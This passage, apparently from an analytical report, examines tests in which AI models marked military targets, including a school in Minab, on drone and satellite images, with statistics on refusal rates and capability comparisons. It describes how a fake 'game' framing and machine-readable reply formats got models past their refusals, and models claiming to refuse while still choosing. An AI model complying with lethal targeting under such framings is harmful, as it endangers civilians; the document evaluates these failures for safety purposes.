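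The simplest method takes the observed rate and adds a margin on either side. It fails badly for the OpenAI models, because with no marks at all the margin shrinks to zero, as if 32 trials had proved that the model would never mark the school. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this problem. Let *p* be the observed rate, *n* the number of trials, and *z* a constant that equals 1.96 for a 95% interval. Then:

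centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Opus 5.5 under the plain request, *p* is 22/32, or 0.6875. The centre is 0.667 and the margin is 0.153, so the interval runs from about 51% to 82%. For a model with no marks in 32 trials, the same formulas give 0% to 11%.

The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, but even its lower end is bad, because a model that marked the school in only half of all trials would still be useless as a check on an old target list. The upper end matters more for the OpenAI models, because a model that marks the school 5% of the time would have about a one in five chance of getting through 32 trials without marking it. "Never marked the school" therefore accurately describes these trials, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of people who live next to a base.

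The game framing made no detectable difference to Opus 5.5. Its score rose from 69% to 72%, a difference of one trial, and another run could easily reverse the order. Headlines about tricking AI into bombing schools therefore don't describe Opus 5.5 well, because it also marked the school without the game framing.

They fit the OpenAI models much better. Astra had the smallest rise of the three, from 0 to 9 marks, but by Fisher's exact test even this would be surprising if the framing had no effect. If the nine trials with a mark were distributed at random among Astra's 64 trials, the first would have a 32 in 64 chance of landing in the game-framing half, the second would then have a 31 in 63 chance, and so on down to 24 in 56 for the ninth. Multiplying these together gives about 0.001. All nine landing in the other half would be equally surprising, so the two-sided probability is about 0.002.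 Chance is an even worse explanation for Sol and Luna, which had larger rises.

The three OpenAI models can't be ranked against one another on these results. Sol's 41% is worse than Astra's 28% by only four trials, and two models with identical long-run rates would differ by at least that much about 43% of the time.

Opus 5.5 marked the school more often than any of the three OpenAI models, even under the game framing. Sol came closest, with 13 marks to Opus 5.5's 23, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Under the plain request, Opus 5.5 marked the school 22 times and the OpenAI models never did. Those zeros may reflect refusals, so they don't establish that OpenAI's models are better at recognising a school.

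### Repeated looks at one place

These calculations treat the 32 trials as independent. That is reasonable for predicting what would happen if Vals repeated the exercise with the same images and prompts, but it can greatly understate the uncertainty about how a model would handle other pictures of the same school.

Suppose that Vals used four images and showed each one eight times. A model might nearly always mark the school in the two wide images, where it is one block among many, and rarely in the two closer ones, where the playground is visible. We would then learn little more from eight trials on one image than from two or three. Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per image and *ρ* measures how alike the answers to the same image are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. With eight trials per image and a *ρ*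 of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, and the 32 trials provide only about as much information as seven independent ones. The interval for Opus 5.5 under the plain request would widen to roughly 34% to 90%. The number of images and the value of *ρ* are invented for this example, but both are plausible.

Repeated trials are even less helpful for predicting how the models would treat schools elsewhere, because the test covers only one place. One model might mark any school near a base about two times in three. Another might mark the Minab school that often because its layout resembles the complex next door, but reliably leave other schools unmarked. Both could score 22 out of 32, and more trials on Minab would not distinguish them. The order of the models might also change elsewhere. Opus 5.5 might do badly on a fenced-off school beside a base and well on a hospital in a city centre, while an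 OpenAI model did the opposite.

Minab is probably harder than most sites. Vals chose a place that human targeteers had already got wrong, and a school on an ordinary residential street would look much less like a military site. Opus 5.5 would therefore probably mark a typical school less than 69% of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because armed forces are most likely to hit a school by mistake when it is near a base.

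The school in Minab is also famous, unlike most schools near bases. A model that recognised the place might avoid marking the school because of the news coverage rather than anything in the picture. Penn's *Could AI Have Recommended Bombing an Iranian School?* describes an informal trial in which one model identified the exact site. But a model that knew it was looking at the site of a real massacre should have been hard to persuade that it was a game, and the OpenAI models all marked the school under the game framing. So recognition probably doesn't explain all of their zeros.

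Testing each model once on each of 32 schools beside different bases would have been far more informative than testing it 32 times on one school. The intervals above would then have applied to schools beside bases in general, provided Vals chose the sites fairly. Adding real barracks of a similar size would have shown whether a model that left the schools unmarked was telling them apart from barracks or just marking very little.

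### Why the newer Opus did worse

Antipov reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 marked the school in 6% of trials, against 69% for Opus 5.5. If Opus 4.6 also had 32 trials, it marked the school twice. Two models with the same long-run rate would produce a gap this large less than once in a million comparisons. So if the figures are right, the two models differ, at least in how they respond to these images.

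The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, in *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране в качестве военных целей* (2026), describes the older model differently. It names Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and its 6% is the share of satellite trials in which that model marked any target at all. It reports that this share was 92% for Opus 5.5. Both outlets could be correct about different models and measures, or one of them could have misread Vals's charts.

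There are reasons to doubt NEWSru's figures. Its 6% and 92% match GPT-6 Astra's two any-target rates on the drone images, and a batch of 32 trials can't produce 92%. But 59 marks out of 64 would give 92%, so the figure could combine the two ways of asking. NEWSru also explains that the number measures willingness to name a target, not how often a model picked civilian sites, so it doesn't seem like a careless slip.

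The main comparison holds under most readings of these figures. The older Opus model marked the school much less often than Opus 5.5, whether 6% is how often it marked the school or how often it marked any target, because a model can't mark the school more often than it marks any target. The gap disappears only if NEWSru's 6% really belongs to Astra and Antipov's figure is also wrong.

The disagreement matters more for explaining the result. If NEWSru is right, Opus 4.6 hardly did the task, and the main change in Opus 5.5 was that it did. The school would then be one of many things that Opus 5.5 marked and Opus 4.6 didn't. If Antipov's figure really measures how often the school was marked, and Opus 4.6 was marking plenty of other targets, then the newer model's judgement about the school got worse, which would be a stranger and more worrying result.

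Anthropic's testing gives some support to the idea that Opus 5.5 is simply more compliant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, and refused malicious requests least often. It also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, in long conversations about tracking and surveillance, which are closely related to targeting. However, none of these tests involved satellite images, and a comparison with Opus 5 can't show what changed since Opus 4.6.

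A second possibility is that Opus 5.5 can make out more detail in images. An older model might detect only a grey smudge where a newer one detects a walled compound with several buildings, so only the newer one would have anything to box. This is conjecture and at best a partial explanation, because a model that could make out individual buildings should also have had a better chance of noticing the fence and the playground.

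Anthropic's overall measure of good behaviour did not reveal the problem. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and in particular was much less likely than recent models to act outside the limits it had been given. That result is compatible with the 69%, because a model that marks a school when someone asks for targets hasn't exceeded its instructions in any obvious way. An audit that mostly tested for disobedience could miss a model that was too obliging. It is unconfirmed whether the audit included any targeting tasks, so this explanation is also a guess.

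Two simple experiments would narrow down the explanations. Vals could ask both models to describe the same images without mentioning targets. If Opus 5.5 called the building a school there but still marked it in the exercise, that would rule out poor image recognition as the cause. Vals could also test the older model with the game framing. If its rate then jumped to around 70%, it had probably been more likely to refuse the task rather than better at judging the school.

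## Telling unwillingness apart from good judgement

A model that never marks the Minab school may have recognised it as a school, or it may have declined to look for targets at all. A single rate doesn't distinguish these cases, because it is the product of two other numbers:

observed rate = share of trials answered × share of answers that mark the object

Suppose one model answers half of its trials and marks the school in half of those answers, while another answers every trial and marks the school a quarter of the time. Both score 25%, but the first model is twice as likely to mark the school when it answers, and a user who persuaded it to stop refusing would see that higher rate.

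### Splitting the school results

Refusal counts on the Minab images would largely show whether a model was unwilling to answer or used good judgement, but they are unconfirmed for every model. But a model has to answer in order to mark the school, so the marking rates set some limits. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials under the plain request, so it answered at least 69% of those trials, and at least 69% of its answers included the school. The OpenAI models marked it in 0% of trials, so they may have refused every time.

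Vals AI reports that convincing models they were in a game almost always got around their refusals. If Opus 5.5 had often refused the plain request, its score should have risen sharply when it was told it was in a game, but it rose by only one trial, from 22 to 23. If the game framing removed every refusal and changed nothing else, Opus 5.5 had been refusing only about 4% of the time. Its high score therefore seems to reflect poor judgement.

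By the same reasoning, the OpenAI models probably leave the school out more often than Opus 5.5 when they answer, though they still mark it far too often for anyone to rely on them. Under the game framing, Astra marked the school in 9 trials, Luna in 11 and Sol in 13. For their judgement to be as bad as Opus 5.5's, they would have had to refuse in roughly 61%, 52% and 43% of trials respectively, even after being told it was a game. That fits badly with Vals's statement, although the statement covers all three exercises and may not hold for these models on satellite images.

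The disputed figures from NEWSru would allow a more direct calculation. If Opus 5.5 marked some target in 92% of satellite trials, it marked the school in three quarters of those trials. If NEWSru's 6% for an older Opus and Antipov's 6% for the school were both correct and described the same model, that model would have marked the school every time it marked anything, and its low score would be due entirely to unwillingness. Given the doubts about NEWSru's numbers, this only illustrates how misleading a low rate could be.

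Even a count of refusals would leave some ambiguity, because a model that returns no boxes for a picture of a tank could be making a mistake or declining without saying so. Vals calls refusals uncommon, yet GPT-6 Astra marked nothing in 94% of its drone trials under the plain request. Astra may have been an exception among the 14 models and refused often, or it may often have returned an answer with no boxes. Researchers should count these empty answers separately from refusals, and ideally check a sample of them against the pictures.

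### What Astra's jump proves

Astra left 94% of the drone trials blank under the plain request, but only 8% when the task was framed as a game. The game framing can't improve a model's ability to see targets, so if the views were the same, an inability to see them can explain at most 8 of the 94 percentage points. Unwillingness is the obvious explanation for the other 86.

Astra may have been careful under the plain request and careless in the game, without ever being unwilling. A game may change what counts as a target, since a player loses nothing by marking a doubtful figure, and in many games anything that moves is a valid target.

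Carefulness can't explain most of the jump. The battlefield contained soldiers and armoured vehicles, which are military targets on any definition. Carefulness alone could produce a rate of 6% only if nearly all of the views contained nothing a careful observer could mark, which would be a strange design for a test of target identification. GPT-6.1 Sol's change of answer about the soldier in the real combat footage also counts against the objection, because the story didn't change whether he was a military target.

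The objection is much stronger for the school. When Astra goes from never marking it to marking it nine times, it may be answering more often, using a looser idea of a target, or both. Opus 5.5 provides a rough check. It seems to have answered nearly every trial under both requests, so any change in its score mostly reflects a change in what it would mark. Its score rose by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 19 to a rise of about 25. A looser standard alone therefore probably doesn't explain Sol's rise of 41 points, but it could explain much of Astra's 28. This assumes that a game affects OpenAI's models the same way it affects Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5 also had less room to get worse.

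### Does it count if the model thought it was a game?

People who defend the models can argue as follows:

1. A model that believes it is in a game believes that nobody will get hurt.
2. A model that believes nobody will get hurt isn't agreeing to hurt anyone.
3. The models believed that they were in a game.

If all three premises are true, compliance under the game framing doesn't show that a model is willing to help with real harm.

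The first premise is fine for ordinary war games. The second is mostly right, though it leaves out carelessness. A person who received what looked like footage of a real soldier, along with an assurance that it was a game, ought to wonder whether it really was a game before pointing out the soldier's location.

The third premise is the doubtful one, because a model might treat the story as permission without believing it. In the battlefield survey, game-like pictures removed most of Opus 5.5's resistance. That is some evidence of belief, since a change of visual style doesn't give permission. There is no similar evidence for the trials in which Vals only told the models about a game. Asking each model at the end of a trial whether the people in the picture were real would be an easy way to get some, though a model might not answer honestly.

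Critics of the safeguards can make a different argument:

1. A safeguard against misuse has to work on users who lie.
2. The models' refusals depend on their believing that the harm is real.
3. The user controls what the models believe about this.

These refusals are therefore a poor safeguard against misuse. The first premise is hard to dispute, although a refusal that stops only honest or lazy users still has some value. The second premise fits Astra very well but Opus 5.5 less well, because Opus 5.5 had little resistance to remove on two of the three exercises.

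The third premise is slightly too strong, but it is close enough to the truth for the conclusion to hold. Developers could train a model to distrust convenient stories, or to refuse to mark people in realistic images even for a game, though this would annoy some game studios. But the user supplies both the words and the pictures, and the survey shows that the pictures can mislead a model too.

The defenders and the critics can both be right, because the defenders' argument is about what the models are willing to do and the critics' is about what users can get them to do. The critics' argument is enough to support Vals's claim that safeguards are insufficient. Vals also suggests that compliance with lethal tasks may add to misalignment risks. The defenders have a point there, because that suggestion is about the models' own tendencies. The game trials are weak evidence for it, and the plain-request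 trials are better evidence.

Account bans, like the classifier that Anthropic described in September, don't depend on how the model interprets a request. Gaidamashko quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the company blocks users when it notices behaviour like that in Vals's examples, and an OpenAI spokesperson as saying it suspends accounts that break its rules. But both safeguards depend on the company noticing the misuse, and a customer who labels combat footage and calls it a game may look a lot like one who is actually making a game.

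### Did Anthropic's models do worst?

According to 格隆汇's *研究：Anthropic等先进AI模型频繁将平民误判为军事目标* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news service, Anthropic's models performed worst and OpenAI's did relatively better, though they also made mistakes. Gaidamashko, whose similar verdict comes from TechCrunch, adds that no model did well. Whether this is right depends on the measure:

| Measure | Models, from fewest marks to most | Company that looks worse |
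|---|---|---|
| Drone images, plain request | GPT-6 Astra; Sonnet 5.5; Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 (tied) | Anthropic |
| Drone images, game framing | Opus 5.5; Sonnet 5.5; GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| School, plain request | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (tied); Opus 4.6; Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| School, game framing | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6 Luna; GPT-6.1 Sol; Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |

The verdict fits Opus 5.5 in the school case, but not the older Opus 4.6. The models' ranking on the drone images reverses once users start lying.

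How much that matters depends on how many users lie. Let *q* be the share of targeting requests that come with a game story. If Opus 5.5 complies 75% of the time under the game framing, as Militarnyi reports, Astra would mark something in 6 + 86*q* percent of drone trials and Opus 5.5 in 71 + 4*q* percent. These rates are equal when *q* is about 0.79, so Astra complies less often unless roughly four in five requests come with the story. Among people who seriously want targets, *q* could easily be higher than that, because anyone who gets a refusal can invent a game in seconds. Opus 5.5 would then look slightly better than Astra, but a tool that complies 75% of the time isn't much less useful to these people than one that complies 92%.

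The verdict also doesn't separate unwillingness from judgement. 格隆汇 describes the models as mistaking civilians for military targets, but Astra's low score under the plain request doesn't show that it made fewer such mistakes per answer. Calling Anthropic's models the worst also requires figures for the other six developers, and those figures are unconfirmed.

### What other tests found

Earlier tests used different models and tasks, so they can't confirm Vals's percentages, but they can show whether willingness and judgement vary separately in other settings. They also help to explain the older Opus's results.

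*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall, is now mainly of historical interest. Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 choose what to strike over many turns in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three chose civilian objects as targets, breaching the principle of distinction at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5.

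None of the models Drinkall tested is known to have been in Vals's test. They chose strikes in a simulated conflict, while Vals used images and never asked its models to choose strikes. Since a simulated crisis is something like a game, Drinkall's results are more comparable to Vals's game framing than to its plain request. Drinkall and Vals both found that models differ a lot and that civilian targets are a common problem. Drinkall's results don't help to rank Anthropic's models, because Drinkall didn't test any of them.

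A multiple-choice benchmark from May 2026 takes almost the opposite approach, with 519 questions in 12 categories drawn from US military doctrine on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. It covers 21 commercial models and, unlike the Minab results, records accuracy and refusals separately. The results showed serious gaps, but the questions test knowledge of rules, and a model that correctly answers that schools are protected can still fail to recognise one from above. Opus 5.5 came out in September, so it can't have been among the 21.

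The most detailed refusal figures come from White Circle's *KillBench* (2026), published in April. It ran more than 1.35 million trials on 15 models from nine providers, using 20 scenarios and six languages. In each trial the model had to choose one of four people who were identical except for a single attribute, such as nationality or religion. In the military scenarios it chose whom to target, and in the rescue scenarios whom to save. White Circle also compared free-text answers with answers in a fixed, machine-readable format. The refusal rates for the military scenarios were:

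| Model | Free text | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 96% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 0% |
| Command A | 36% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 1% | 0% |
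| Mistral Large | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 66% |

This is nearly the reverse of the press verdict. In free text, Anthropic's four models refused every time, and OpenAI's refused in most trials. But choosing which person to kill is much closer to a strike decision than marking objects in an image is, and models typically refuse to make strike decisions. There was also no right answer, because the four people differed only in ways that should be irrelevant. *KillBench* therefore measures willingness and bias, not whether a model can distinguish a medic from a rifleman.

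White Circle draws two conclusions that its own table only partly supports. The first is that refusals collapse in the fixed format. That is true of Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Opus 4.5 and 4.6 hardly changed and Kimi K2.5 refused far more often. The second is that newer models refuse less, for which it cites Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 refused almost exactly as often as Opus 4.5 on the military scenarios. The large drop was in the rescue scenarios, where a model's help is much less worrying. Free-text refusals there fell from 99% for Opus 4.5 to 41% for Opus 4.6.

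Some of the compliance that Vals found under the plain request may come from the reply format. The replies that Vals prints from Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are in a machine-readable format, and a request for boxes on an image probably requires one too. That wouldn't make the results unrealistic, since software built on these models normally uses such formats, as White Circle notes.

White Circle also found that models sometimes wrote that they refused to choose and would pick at random, then picked the same religion or nationality more than 40% of the time. A researcher who looked only at what the models wrote would have wrongly counted those trials as refusals.

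Opus 4.6 is the only model known to appear in both *KillBench* and Vals's test. It almost always refused to pick human targets in April, which makes it more plausible that unwillingness explains its 6% result on the Minab school.

Penn's informal trial supports this. Penn gave five models an unlabelled satellite image of the school and asked them to describe it and say whether they could see military or police activity. Because Penn didn't ask for targets, the models had little reason to refuse. Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said they could see such activity, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 Plus did not. If Opus 4.6 really mistook the school for a military site, its low score in Vals's exercise was due more to refusal than to better judgement.

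This is weak evidence, because Penn reports only one answer per model and the question encouraged the models to find something military. If the image included part of the neighbouring base, a yes might have been correct. Penn's test also shares only the location and Opus 4.6 with the Vals test. OpenAI's model did better than Anthropic's here too, but that would happen a quarter of the time if both models answered yes or no at random.

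Sukhareva (2026), in *Did AI Misidentify the Minab School?*, described another small experiment with Claude in March. Claude was shown the satellite image as a supposed game screenshot and called the school a secondary target, citing its flat roof, its warehouse-like outline and its distance from homes. One would expect these reasons from a model that had misread the building, and none of them suggests that it thought schools were acceptable targets in a game. A model's stated reasons can be unreliable, but this is some evidence that a game can reveal bad judgement as well as cause it.

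### Testing against the law of armed conflict

Three principles of the law of armed conflict are especially relevant to targeting. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to check a target and spare civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Whether a model marks a school as a target is relevant to distinction. A test of precaution would have to allow answers that express uncertainty and recommend that somebody check the building, but an instruction to mark every visible target discourages such answers. Proportionality is harder still to test with images, because nobody can tell from a picture how much a commander would gain from the attack.

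Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argue for such testing in Opinio Juris. They write that the tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decision support. They want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, rather than leave the public to find evidence of harm afterwards. Drinkall's results support their argument, because a fourfold difference in civilian strikes makes the choice of model a legal and moral decision as well as a technical one.

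Shoker and Dorsey also think testing a model on its own is not enough, because a model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently in a rushed military operation. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. An officer working at that speed is unlikely to notice that the model has marked a school as a target.

Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, is more pessimistic. Khlaaf argues that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial because people tend to trust machines, and that language models are far less reliable than defence systems have long been required to be. If Khlaaf is right, a legal test would mostly confirm that armed forces shouldn't be using the models. That result would still be useful, but a test that is too easy to pass could do harm by making an unreliable system look approved.

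Better judgement also makes a model more useful for targeting. If Anthropic taught Opus 5.5 to leave out schools and medics but not to refuse, an armed group would get a more accurate tool. It is therefore more important that a model on public sale refuses, whatever the user claims. Judgement matters much more when an army has licensed a model for targeting, because a model that refuses is no use for that purpose. The case for legal testing is strongest for the military versions, which Vals did not test. Shoker and Dorsey report that armed forces deploy these tools without transparent testing.

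## Open-weight models compared with closed ones

A developer can retrain a closed model or cut off customers who misuse it, but it can't alter a copy of an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded or stop them from using it. It would therefore be more worrying if the open-weight models in Vals AI's test were also the more willing ones. The confirmed rates can't show whether they were, because they cover only closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but there is some indirect evidence.

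### Which models were open

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the clearest open-weight model in the test. Wright (2026), in *Research Sheds New Light On DeepSeek’s Safety Risks*, calls DeepSeek the poster child for open weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro became open-weight shortly before Vals published. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Vals may have run some Kimi trials before then, through a hosted service, but the underlying model would probably have been the same.

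Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026. The model has 594 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at each step, so it needs little computing power for its size. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) ranks it level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in general ability and predicts that it will become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights are released. Thinking Machines Lab planned to release the weights the week after the announcement, but this has not been confirmed, so the model may have been open or closed when Vals published its results on 17 November.

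Meta's model can't be classed as open-weight or closed. Wright notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, is a prominent champion of open weights, but that doesn't establish which Meta model Vals tested.

### Were the open-weight models more willing?

The battlefield survey is the only exercise with confirmed behaviour from both open-weight and closed models. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all kept reporting people after the first strike. Any difference would have to be in how soon each model stopped, but when the two open-weight models stopped is unconfirmed. The only confirmed information about Inkling 2 Small is Vals's general statement that every model gave targets at least some of the time.

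According to Terrill, about half of the models identify targets immediately. If that means seven of the 14, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would be two of them. Sonnet 5.5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were more reluctant, and GPT-6 Luna probably was too, since it never marked the Minab school under the plain request. Five of the other eight models would then have complied immediately.

Five out of eight is a higher share than two out of six, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 59% of the time. The eight probably also include some closed models, perhaps from Google or xAI. The five that complied immediately could include all of DeepSeek, Kimi and Inkling, or none of them.

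Even if all three open-weight models behaved the same way, that would be weak evidence that open-weight models differ from closed ones. If seven of 14 models comply immediately, three picked at random will all behave the same way about 19% of the time. If Meta's model turned out to be open-weight too, the chance of all four behaving alike would still be 7%. Researchers would need nearly 60 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between, say, 75% of open-weight models complying and 50% of closed ones. There aren't that many leading models to test, so comparing individual models' compliance rates would be more useful than counting how many comply.

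White Circle's *KillBench*, which tested older model versions, had mixed results. In free text, the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek v3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 235B rarely refused its military scenarios, but so did the closed American models Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. In the fixed reply format, Kimi K2.5 refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. These results are exceptions to any general claim that open-weight models are more willing to comply.

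### Country, access and developer

Country of origin overlaps heavily with access among the named models:

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro | None named |
| American | Inkling 2 Small, if its weights came out on time | The Claude and GPT models |

Inkling 2 Small is the only named model that could help separate the two explanations, access and country. If it behaved like DeepSeek and Kimi, that would support access, and if it behaved like most of the American models, that would support country. Either result would come from a single model, and its developer's training choices could explain it equally well.

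Models from the same developer can also differ widely. By Antipov's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 are 63 percentage points apart in how often they marked the Minab school, though both are closed models from the same American company. A gap that large between a Chinese model and an American one therefore wouldn't have to be explained by country. On the present evidence, a model's country of origin and whether its weights are open explain nothing beyond what its developer and version already explain.

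Open-weight models could plausibly refuse either less or more often than closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model might put little effort into refusals, because users can train them away, or it might take more care than the developer of a closed model, because it can't add a filter later.

Thinking Machines Lab seems closer to the careful type of developer. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) acknowledges that a release cannot be undone and that developers must ask what happens if somebody removes the guardrails. Before releasing its first Inkling models, the company ran its own evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained the models further to find out how dangerous they could become. Its examples of dangerous fields were those testers usually cover, such as hacking and biological weapons. It is unconfirmed whether anyone tested Inkling 2 Small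 on military targeting.

When deciding whether to release those first models, the company mainly considered whether the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. This standard is reasonable for one company, since withholding a model achieves little when equally dangerous ones are freely available. Its weakness is that if every developer uses it, the least careful release determines how much risk the rest can accept. If DeepSeek and Kimi will already mark targets, a new model that does the same adds little risk by this measure and passes.

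### Usage policies and licences

Customers of a closed model accept the developer's rules when they open an account. Anthropic considers uses like those in the test a breach of its rules. OpenAI says it suspends accounts that break its rules, but this leaves open whether drawing boxes on a drone picture would count as a violation.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including for profit, as long as they keep certain notices. It doesn't ban military use. The company can set stricter rules for Tinker, its own service, but those rules wouldn't bind someone who runs the weights elsewhere. The current terms for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro are unconfirmed, as are the rules that Google, Meta and xAI apply to targeting.

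A ban in an open-weight model's licence would mostly deter people who worry about being sued. A defence contractor might obey it, but the threat of a copyright suit won't deter an armed group willing to bomb an ambulance. Such a group would also ignore a closed model's usage policy, but that policy at least gives the provider grounds to close the account.

### How the developers responded

Gaidamashko reports that Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said its teams had already been working on further safeguards when Vals published. Anthropic said these would take effect soon.

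OpenAI's planned alignment updates on drones won't help much unless they hold up under the game framing. Astra already marked very little when Vals asked plainly, so an update that only made it refuse plain requests more often would leave its main weakness. Anthropic can improve Opus 5.5 more easily, because it mostly complied without any cover story. Training it to refuse plain requests would at least stop people who don't bother to lie, though Astra's results suggest it wouldn't stop many others.

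No replies from Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Thinking Machines Lab are confirmed. Reporters may simply not have asked them, since the coverage concentrated on Anthropic and OpenAI. No developer is confirmed to have deployed a new safeguard since the report.

### Controls that a download removes

Most of the promised remedies depend on the developer running the model itself:

| Measure | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
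|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works until users find a way round it | Users can also train the refusals away |
| Blocking classifier | The developer can add one at any time | Works only if the person running the copy installs it |
| Account ban | The developer can shut a user out | There is no account to close |
| Later update | The developer can withdraw the old version | The old version keeps working |
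| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Lasts | Lasts unless users train the model on that material |

Many people use open-weight models through a hosted service, where the host can filter requests and ban accounts just as OpenAI can. Those controls disappear only when somebody runs their own copy, but the people who most need to avoid the controls have the strongest reason to run one themselves.

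Moonshot AI has already tried the measure in the last row. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. Thinking Machines Lab is interested in similar methods for dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, but calls them an open research question. These methods would probably work much worse for targeting. A model can be useful for most things without detailed knowledge of how to break into computers, but marking targets mostly requires the ability to recognise a truck or a person, which a model can't do without.

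Anthropic's newer Opus marked the Minab school far more often than the older Opus did, so a customer who moved to the latest version got a worse model in this respect. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using any version of it, whether it behaved best or worst.

In November, the closed models' advantage was largely theoretical for targeting, because no filter blocked any of Vals's requests to them either. Anthropic had announced new classifiers in September, after finding that people had misused Claude for weapons development. It said they would block requests related to that work, but a request to draw boxes on a picture may look quite different from a request for help with a weapon's software. Anthropic accepts that such filters will be imperfect but argues that it is better to start with one and improve it. It could extend its filters to targeting for every Claude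 user at once, while DeepSeek can't do the same for people who have already downloaded V4.1 Flash.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

If open-weight models were much worse at military tasks, their lack of controls would matter less. Anthropic's September report compared Kimi K3, an open-weight predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with several closed Claude models. Some of the tasks involved finding people, and others involved writing software for simulated drones:

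| Task | Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photos: median error | 385 km | 384 km | 181 km | 37 km |
| Photos placed within 1 km | 16.7% | 9.9% | 18.0% | 23.7% |
| Locating people from a week of their posts: median error | 26.4 km | 31.3 km | 21.7 km | 20.1 km |
| Simulated drops within 5 m of a stationary target | 83% | 92% | Nearly all | 92% |
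| Simulated hits on a vehicle, all settings together | 1.6% | 0.7% | 20% | 13% |

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends greatly on the task. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was far behind on the hardest engineering, where Opus 5's software hit the vehicle about 12 times as often. Kimi K3 was much closer at finding people. It placed nearly as many photos within a kilometre as Opus 5, and it beat Sonnet 5 at locating people from their posts. GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, had a median error of 31.0 km on the posts, almost the same as Sonnet 5's.

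Anthropic also had models work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person, using invented social media posts. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best models on the easy and medium cases, but fell behind when the evidence was noisier or the people hid their tracks better. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take a person two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

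The people-finding tasks are closer to marking targets in a drone picture than the engineering tasks are, though none of them is the same. Their results suggest that an open-weight model can be useful for targeting without matching the best closed ones. Anthropic concludes that open-weight models are "close enough behind that the gap should not be mistaken for safety."

Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits from showing that its models are ahead. Showing that open-weight models are dangerous would also support its case for stricter policy. Its report also calls for protecting democracies' lead in computing power. These interests could bias the results in different directions, which is mildly reassuring, but an independent repeat would be better. The drone tasks were simulations, and Anthropic regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities because they had no internet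 access and little human help.

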